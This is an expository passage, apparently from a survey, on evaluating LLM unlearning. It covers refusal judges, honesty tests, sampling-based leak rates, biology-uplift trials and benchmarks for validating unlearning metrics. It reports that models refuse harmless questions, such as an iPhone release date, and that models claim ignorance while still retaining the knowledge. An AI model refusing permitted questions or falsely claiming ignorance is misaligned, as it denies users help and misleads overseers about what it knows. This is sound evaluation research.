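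The average mark for retention can hide worse answers. TRU averaged 4.19, almost the same as the base model's 4.21, but its specificity fell from 3.45 to 2.56 and its logic from 3.64 to 2.88. A rise in readability from 5.53 to 7.13 offset these losses. TRU also scored only 45.8% on MMLU, about 12 points below what Li and colleagues measured for the same base model. In another experiment, the researchers left the reasoning out of TRU's training, and the model then refused even a question about a term in Tendai Buddhism. It still got 7.53 for readability on the retain questions, alongside 0.15 for specificity.

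RMU's results raise doubts about how stable the judge's marks are. Its retention quality is 6.48 in the biology half of the study and 3.57 in the cybersecurity half, yet its MMLU accuracy is 57.1% in both. Either two quite different models happened to have the same accuracy, or the judge gave very different marks to similar answers. The biology mark is also well above the base model's, although nobody would expect unlearning to improve a model's general knowledge.

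The design of the comparison also favours TRU. DeepSeek's model wrote the refusals that TRU learns from, and it was instructed to decline, avoid the content of the question and offer an alternative, which are the three things the judge rewards. Liao and colleagues checked for bias by using Qwen3-plus as a second judge, and TRU's unlearning quality fell only from 5.90 to 5.46. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek's model simply gives higher scores to its own style. But they ran the check only on TOFU, and both judges used the same criteria, so TRU still had the advantage of training on refusals that fit those criteria. They report no comparison of either judge with human graders.

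Reading the answers is still worthwhile because they can explain why a model failed, while a score shows only that it did. When the researchers described the forbidden subject too broadly, as "personal information" rather than "author profile", TRU refused to say when the first iPhone came out. Its reasoning treated the release date as personal information about the product. A retain test would have recorded a wrong answer without showing that the training instructions caused it.

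### Does the model admit that it doesn't know?

A judge who rewards refusals assumes that refusing is the right response to a question about forgotten material. Gu and colleagues argue for a similar standard, which they call honesty. By their definition, an honest unlearned model stays useful and honest about the knowledge it keeps. On the forgotten subject, it acknowledges that it doesn't know, and it does so consistently when the question is rephrased or repeated. They count it as dishonest to give the forgotten answer confidently, make up a substitute, or claim ignorance at first but drop the claim later.

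They tested nine methods, mostly with about 1,200 open questions based on the WMDP biology test. A program identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I don't know." After each refusal, the researchers asked the model whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The last column of the table comes from a separate multiple-choice test with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The researchers laid out the questions in seven ways and measured the share of questions on which the model chose that option. The column gives the standard deviation of this share across the seven layouts. BLUR here is a variant of RMU, not the benchmark of the same name, and ReVa is the method the paper proposes.

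| Method, on Zephyr-7B | Refuses at first | Still refuses when asked again | Variation between layouts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 12.1 |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 5.5 |
| RMU, then IDK training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 22.7 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 2.2 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 4.5 |

RMU lowers forget accuracy to near chance, but the model still almost never says it doesn't know. Its measured refusal rate is 1.4%, and the true rate may well be zero, because the program that detects refusals wrongly flagged about 2.3% of ordinary answers in a comparison with GPT-4.1-mini's judgments. Training the RMU model to say "I don't know" produces many refusals, but more than half of them disappear after one follow-up question.

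For ReVa, Gu and colleagues recorded the model's activations while it declined 20 questions that nobody could answer, then trained it to produce similar activations, rather than specific wording, on forget text. The refusals were more stable over one follow-up, but in a longer test with reworded questions, the refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

The follow-up test asks the model, yes or no, whether it is sure it doesn't know, and counts a yes as standing by the refusal. A model that agreed with everything would therefore get a perfect score for stability. Dropping the refusal also doesn't necessarily reveal anything, since the model may then invent an answer.

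One of the seven layouts was standard. Of the other six, one reminded the model to choose "I don't know" if it was unsure, and the rest changed the line breaks, put a word in capitals, used lowercase letters for the options, used the names of Greek letters, or swapped those names around. These changes had a very large effect on some gradient-ascent models, though they shouldn't affect whether a model knows something. On a second base model, a variant of NPO chose "I don't know" 57.14% of the time, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points. A model would get exactly these figures if it chose that option for every question in four of the layouts and for none in the other three. The result was the same when an irrelevant sentence about the weather replaced "I don't know", so the model's choice depended only on the layout.

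ReVa's low variation is less impressive because the model rarely chose "I don't know" in any layout, which left little room for variation. The average was 7.2% in one of the paper's tables and 3.2% in another. Yet the model refused about 61% of the open questions on the same subject. By the paper's standard of consistency, a model that admits ignorance in conversation but picks an answer in a test isn't fully honest. The researchers acknowledge that multiple choice remains a weakness.

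Saying "I don't know" can itself be false. On the second base model, IDK+AP refused 15% of the open questions but kept a forget accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 71.1% for the base model, so the refusals were inaccurate. ReVa builds on RMU, and relearning tests have restored almost all the accuracy that RMU removes. Gu and colleagues did not study relearning in any depth, but if the knowledge also survives in a ReVa model, "I don't know" accurately describes what the model can output, but not what it contains. Honesty scores therefore help judge how an unlearned model treats ordinary users, but they can't show that the knowledge is gone.

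### Asking the same question many times

Most tests of written answers use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually sample instead, choosing each token at random according to its probability, so a user who asks again can get a different answer. If one sampled answer reveals a fact with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent answers reveals it is

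$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each sampled answer has a $p = 2\%$ chance of leaking the information, the chance that at least one of 50 independent samples leaks it is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Greedy decoding would usually show no leak, because an answer that appears one time in fifty is seldom the most probable one.

The calculation has to be done separately for each question. Suppose the average leak rate is still 2%, but half the questions leak 4% of the time and the other half never leak. After 50 answers to each question, about 87% of the leaky questions will have leaked at least once. That is about 43% of all questions, rather than the 64% expected if every question leaked 2% of the time.

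Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed measuring leakage from many sampled answers and reporting an upper bound on its probability. The bound matters most when no leak appears. If $n$ answers are all clean, the highest leak rate that is still plausible at a confidence level of $1-\alpha$ is

$$1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

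If a model gives 50 answers and none reveals the fact, its leak rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. With 1,024 such answers, the number the researchers generated for one TOFU question, the upper limit falls to 0.3%. Even at that rate, a user who asked 50 times would have about a 14% chance of seeing the fact.

They applied this to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Having few samples can raise an upper bound, but that can't fully explain this result. If every question had the same number of samples, all the questions without leaks would share the lowest bound, which must be at most 10% because 62% of the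 questions had bounds in that range. The model must therefore have leaked at least once on each of the other 38%.

Sampling can also reveal differences between methods that greedy decoding misses. On one TOFU question, Scholten and colleagues found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores but clearly different spreads of sampled answers. For gradient ascent and GradDiff, the average sampled score matched the greedy one, so the greedy score reflected the typical answer but not the worst.

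Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that an average leak rate doesn't describe someone who keeps asking until an answer gives the fact away. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. They generate more answers than they need and work out what a random selection of $k$ would contain. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the estimate is

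$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 4 leaks in 200 answers and $k = 50$, this gives 69%. The simpler formula gives 64% when used with the observed rate of 2%. Its estimates are too low on average because the true rate is uncertain and the formula curves downwards.

On TOFU, the news half of MUSE and WMDP, leakage rose sharply with the number of answers for almost every existing method, but the methods ranked mostly as they did under greedy decoding. Published comparisons between methods may therefore be more reliable than claims that any of them has made a model forget.

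These tests need a control too, because sampling many answers gives a model many chances to guess. One MUSE question asks for the new number of a bus route in Poland that used to be 666, and the answer is 669. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, three unlearned models gave the right number at least once in 64 answers, and so did the model retrained without the forget text. The new number was probably easy to guess, and a guess with a 2% chance of being right would appear at least once in 64 answers about 73% of the time. The right comparison is between the leak rates of the unlearned and retrained models for the same number of answers.

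If a model leaks the correct answer once in 50 responses, that is enough to breach a privacy promise or reproduce protected text. It is much less useful to someone trying to follow a technical procedure, because the other 49 answers may look just as convincing. How much a given leak rate matters therefore depends on whether the user can check the answers.

Letter scoring can't be extended in this way. The most probable letter is the same every time, and if the software sampled letters instead, a model guessing at random would pick the right letter at least once in ten attempts on 94% of the questions.

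### From test scores to practical help

Written answers still show only what a model says in reply to a question, but how much it helps someone who wants to cause harm depends on much more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high WMDP score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, and a person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

They did test one link in this chain, using the sensitive questions they had withheld from the public benchmark. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those 122 questions too, which is good evidence that the forgetting extended beyond the published test. With 122 questions, the standard error at chance level is 3.9 points, so the check could detect a large remainder of knowledge but not a small one. Because it was another question-and-answer test, it also doesn't show whether anyone would find the unlearned model less helpful.

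The most direct evidence on practical help comes from a randomized laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), though it did not test unlearning. The trial compared 77 novices who could use language models with 76 who had only the internet. The main outcome was whether they completed all of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), and five without them (6.6%).

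This result leaves open whether language models helped. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Among participants who stayed to the end, 79.7% of the group with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. That comparison excludes people who dropped out and is one of several secondary results, so it is weaker evidence than a main outcome would be.

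For unlearning, the trial mainly shows how indirectly a WMDP score measures the outcome people care about. A fall in forget accuracy from 64% to 31% is large and precisely measured. But if ordinary models made no measurable difference to whether novices finished the work, a trial of the same size could hardly have detected a benefit from removing their knowledge. Suppose a base model raised the success rate to 10% and unlearning brought it back down to 5%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trial's result also applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025, and could be different with more capable models or more experienced users.

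Tests on a computer are easier to run because they need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without language models on existing question sets and on longer design and coding problems. Its researchers tracked model use on their own platform but couldn't rule out that people in the control group used a model elsewhere. In one long virology task, they gave participants the published paper describing the underlying system. They think this probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because everyone started with the most important source. They describe the task as closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature.

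WMDP tests what a model can recall without help, but someone who already has the right paper needs a model that can read and explain it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer from a supplied abstract, while those with circuit breaking often couldn't. Two models with the same low forget accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how much they help someone with access to the relevant papers.

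## How can an unlearning metric itself be tested?

Letter accuracy, text accuracy, judges' scores and leak rates can rank the same unlearned models in different orders. Researchers can check which measure to trust by trying each one on models whose training data they chose, so that they already know what each model learned. A good metric should separate models that learned the material from models that never saw it. It should also lead to the same conclusion after a harmless change to the model, such as rounding its weights, since rounding doesn't add knowledge.

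Suppose three models learned a subject and three did not, and the metric is accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned the subject | 62%, 48%, 39% |
| Never learned it | 41%, 33%, 27% |

Pairing each model in the first row with each in the second gives nine pairs. The metric orders a pair correctly if the model that learned the subject scores higher. It does this for every pair except 39% against 41%, so its share of correct pairs is 8/9, or 0.89. Statisticians call this share the AUC (area under the curve). A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

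AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value doesn't justify a target such as 25%. All three ignorant models here score above 25%, so a researcher who required chance-level accuracy would reject all of them. A cut-off of 45% would sort five of the six models correctly, but a researcher would need both kinds of model to find it.

### A reference trained without the forget data

The ideal reference is a model retrained on everything except the forget set, which the unlearned model should match. TOFU makes such a reference cheap, because no existing model knows its invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another on only those it should keep. In the most common setting, the forget set covers 20 authors and 400 questions. For each question, they compare how probable the model finds a right answer and a wrong one. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues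 (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, write this truth ratio as

$$\text{truth ratio}=\frac{p(\text{right answer, reworded})}{p(\text{right answer, reworded})+p(\text{wrong answer})}$$

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.03 and the wrong answer 0.01, the ratio is 0.75. TOFU's original version divides the smaller probability by the larger, so it gives 1/3 here and would still give 1/3 if the two probabilities were swapped. Dorna and colleagues changed the formula because they wanted to measure knowledge, and such a measure has to depend on which answer is more probable.

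TOFU then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the 400 ratios from the unlearned model with the 400 from the retrained one. For every value, the test finds the share of each model's ratios that lie below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU reports this p-value as "forget quality", and higher is better. An advantage over forget accuracy is that a model fails the test if it has forgotten too much or too little.

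A high p-value doesn't prove that the two models match, because it also depends on the number of questions. A gap of 15 percentage points gives a p-value below 0.001 with 400 questions but about 0.8 with 40. The test also ignores which questions produced which ratios, so two models could pass while answering different questions correctly.

MUSE, the benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, has six criteria. The model should not reproduce the forget text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that the text was in its training data. It should also keep its other knowledge, and the unlearning method should still work when deletion requests are larger or repeated.

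The third criterion uses membership inference, which tries to tell training texts from similar texts the model never saw. On a model that never trained on the forget set, it should do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. In practice the two groups of texts differ in other ways, so the AUC might be 0.6 even on the retrained model. As Dorna and colleagues explain, MUSE therefore uses the retrained model's result as the target. In this example, an unlearned model at 0.5 would have overshot the target of 0.6.

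### Why WMDP and MMLU lack this reference

TOFU and MUSE add the forget material in a short round of fine-tuning, so training a reference model without it takes one more short round. The WMDP and MMLU experiments start from models that companies or research groups have already pretrained. A reference model for them would need a new pretraining run without hazardous biology, or without economics. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models.

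Money alone would not solve the problem. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers who work on such models don't control the training set and don't know what the model learned from which documents. The forget text they use may not have been in the training set.

A paper can use different standards to evaluate the same method on different benchmarks. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) compares its models with a retrained reference model on TOFU, but with the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing on WMDP.

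### The OpenUnlearning experiment

Dorna and colleagues used TOFU to test 12 metrics on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They trained 30 models that learned the facts about the 20 authors and 30 that did not. They varied the training material within each group so that a metric that merely detected familiar phrasing would do badly. Some of the first group learned from the original questions and answers, some from reworded answers and some from biographies. Some of the second group learned false answers to the same questions, or biographies of real celebrities. A metric's faithfulness is its AUC over the 900 pairs of one model from each group.

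For robustness, they took roughly 400 unlearned models and changed them in two ways. One was quantization. The other was a relearning test on the forget set itself, with the retrained model getting the same training for comparison. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, restate the two formulas, in which a higher metric value means more remaining knowledge:

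$$Q=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{value before}}{\text{value after}},\,1\right),\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{gain of the retrained model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\,1\right)$$

If quantization doubles a metric from 0.3 to 0.6, $Q$ is 0.5. Quantization can't have added the knowledge, so the first value was misleadingly low. If relearning raises the metric by 0.4 in the unlearned model and 0.2 in the retrained one, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model gained more, apparently because it still had some of the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues left out any model that had lost more than 20% of its general ability or that the metric did not class as unlearned. They combined the results with harmonic means, which stay low if any component is low. The table shows half of the metrics.

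| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for a right answer over a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
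| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap between the written answer and the right one | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (LOSS) | Whether the forget text looks like training text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength performed best overall. If a model needs to see the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to complete it, the extraction strength is 0.7. Truth ratio was the most faithful but did poorly under relearning. Membership inference separated the two groups of models well, but quantization often reversed its result.

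The small differences in faithfulness are not enough to favor one metric over another. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 30 models are variations on a few training runs. The models learned about TOFU's fictitious authors in a brief round of fine-tuning, so a metric that works on TOFU might miss knowledge from pretraining, which may be more deeply embedded.

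None of the 12 metrics is multiple-choice accuracy, although OpenUnlearning can run both WMDP and MMLU. Filling this gap would be fairly easy, because Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 models and Feng and colleagues have already used multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Anyone could give those questions to the 60 models with known training data and compute the AUC. A low AUC would need to be checked by scoring the text of the answers instead of their letters, because a one-billion-parameter model may have learned an author's birthplace and still be bad at choosing letters.

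### What the follow-ups changed

Lee, Kim and Jo object that the two formulas penalise only increases. If quantization damages a model's writing and ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2, $Q$ is a perfect 1, although the metric has halved and the knowledge may not have changed. They replace it with

$$Q=1-\frac{|\text{after}-\text{before}|}{\text{after}+\text{before}}$$

which gives 0.67 in this case, and they change $R$ in the same way. They then tested 20 metrics on 150 unlearned models. Extraction strength was still the best of the metrics that use only a model's outputs, at 0.88 overall. But truth ratio fell to 0.54 and ROUGE to 0.46, while a version of ROUGE with reworded answers dropped from 0.72 to 0.21. The two studies used different sets of unlearned models, so the new formulas may not explain all of this.

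The unlearning depth score, which Lee, Kim and Jo propose themselves, ranked first. It uses activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another while both process the same text. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original one and measure how much less probable the right answer becomes. If the original model can still produce the answer from the copied activations, the unlearned model must have kept the knowledge. Repeating this with the retrained model shows how large the drop should be if the knowledge is absent. In one example, copying a middle layer from the retrained model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30, and copying it from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.30, so that layer had lost only 23% of what it should have.

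The score had a faithfulness of 0.97 and an overall result of 0.95. Since the same team designed the metric and the revised formulas, an independent test would be stronger evidence than the ranking. In a separate, more convincing check, the team applied the score to models that had never seen 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set, and got 0.00, 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. AUC can't show whether a metric measures partial knowledge in proportion, which matters because unlearned models often have partial knowledge.

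They also tried the score without a retrained model, using only the drop in probability. The ranking of the 150 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994, but the scores no longer had a fixed scale from intact to erased. Researchers could in principle rank models unlearned on WMDP this way, but the team has so far validated the score only on TOFU.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on a model that handles images as well as text. The experiment includes classification accuracy, the metric most similar to forget accuracy in these three studies.

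| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Classification accuracy ordered only about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random numbers. Its high robustness means little, because a metric that gave every model the same value would be perfectly robust. This result gives reason to doubt forget accuracy but does not measure its reliability, since the questions concerned people shown in images and the facts again came from fine-tuning. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure word overlap, did very well here, whereas ROUGE did badly in Lee, Kim and Jo's test. The best metric depends on the model,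 the material and the robustness formula.

Chen and colleagues also report a combined forgetting score for ten unlearning methods, but it barely separates the original model from one retrained without the data to be forgotten. The original model scored 0.687 and the retrained model 0.696. Gradient ascent scored 0.774, well above the retrained model, while its general ability fell to 0.066 from the original model's 0.421. If the paper had reported scores for only the ten methods, readers could not have detected how small the gap is between the original and retrained models.

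### Removing data or removing a concept

A retrained reference depends on what the researchers leave out of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two goals that the literature calls by one name. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, $S_{\text{full}}$ every example in $D$ of the concept that $S$ illustrates, and $A$ the training procedure. The two references are

$$A(D\setminus S)\quad\text{for removing data},\qquad A(D\setminus S_{\text{full}})\quad\text{for removing a concept.}$$

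They call the first goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second.

Suppose a thousand web pages state that Mercury has the shortest year, and the owner of one page asks a company to remove that page's data from a model. A model retrained without the page would still learn the fact from the other 999. If the goal is to remove the data, the unlearned model should answer correctly, and a forget accuracy of 25% would be a mistake. If the goal is to remove the concept, the model should no longer contain the fact, even though the unlearning method may have been given only a few of the thousand pages.

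Membership inference suits the first goal because it tests whether the model trained on particular texts. It can fail badly for the second, because an unlearned model might show no trace of the 50 virology papers in the forget set and still retain knowledge of the subject from thousands of others. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider membership inference on the forget set inappropriate for judging whether dangerous knowledge has been removed.

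Forget accuracy has the opposite weakness. It suits the removal of a concept, but when the goal is to remove data, it rewards a method for destroying knowledge that the model should have kept. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues gave GradDiff a forgetting score of 0.97, compared with 0.31 for a model retrained without the data, so GradDiff had forgotten far more than the missing data could explain. It ranked first of eight methods on forgetting and general ability alone, but last once they added a privacy score that rewards similarity to the retrained model.

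After gradient ascent or NPO, a model may stop producing a target sentence but still express the same content in other words. The method has then failed if the goal was to remove the concept, but it may have worked if the goal was to delete one text, because a model retrained without that text might also know the content from elsewhere. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open which of the two goals NPO is good for.

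The goal in WMDP is to remove a concept. Ataee and Triantafillou place TOFU and the news half of MUSE closer to removing data, with the Harry Potter half in between. In TOFU the two goals largely coincide, because the forget set contains everything the model read about the invented authors, so $S$ and $S_{\text{full}}$ are the same. A method evaluated on TOFU never has to generalise from a sample to a whole field, as it must on WMDP. The metric tests have the same limit. They show whether a metric can detect facts stated in the forget set, but not whether it can detect related knowledge that the forget set left out.

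The definition for concepts also has a gap, which its proposers acknowledge. It may be impossible to list $S_{\text{full}}$, and some abilities come from so many different examples that no natural subset exists. Hazardous virology is probably a borderline case, since an ordinary textbook chapter can teach some of the basics needed for something dangerous.

### Filtered models as a substitute

For WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come closest to the second kind of reference. They learned everything in one ordinary pretraining run, so the doubts about recently taught facts don't apply to them. They are also undamaged, which makes it possible to distinguish missing knowledge from damage to the model.

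A filtered model and a model with circuit breaking already provide one test of multiple-choice accuracy. On the 868 less guessable biology questions, the model with circuit breaking scored slightly lower, which suggested it was more ignorant, but further training showed that it still held knowledge the filtered model had never learned. Text scoring ranked the two correctly, though by a small margin. One pair can't give a meaningful AUC, and a set as large as Dorna and colleagues' would take 60 pretraining runs.

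A filtered model is also only an approximation of a perfectly unlearned one, because the filters removed harmless biology too. A perfect method could therefore score higher than the filtered model on questions where general biology helps, and a method that matches the filtered model's score on those questions may have removed too much.

The reference is also specific to one model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model can serve as a control for their unfiltered one, which had the same size and otherwise similar training. The filtered model's accuracy of about 40% on the full biology test is not a target for Zephyr-7B or Qwen3-14B, which learned from different data. Even as a control for the unfiltered model, one filtered run is a single sample, because retraining with a different random seed gives somewhat different weights. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore define both goals by comparing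 distributions of models.

Activation patching would probably not work well between separately pretrained models either. In TOFU, the original and retrained models start from the same Llama model and differ only by a short round of fine-tuning, so their activations have nearly the same format. Two models pretrained from scratch may represent the same fact quite differently. If one model then failed to read activations copied from the other, that would be weak evidence about what the other has learned.
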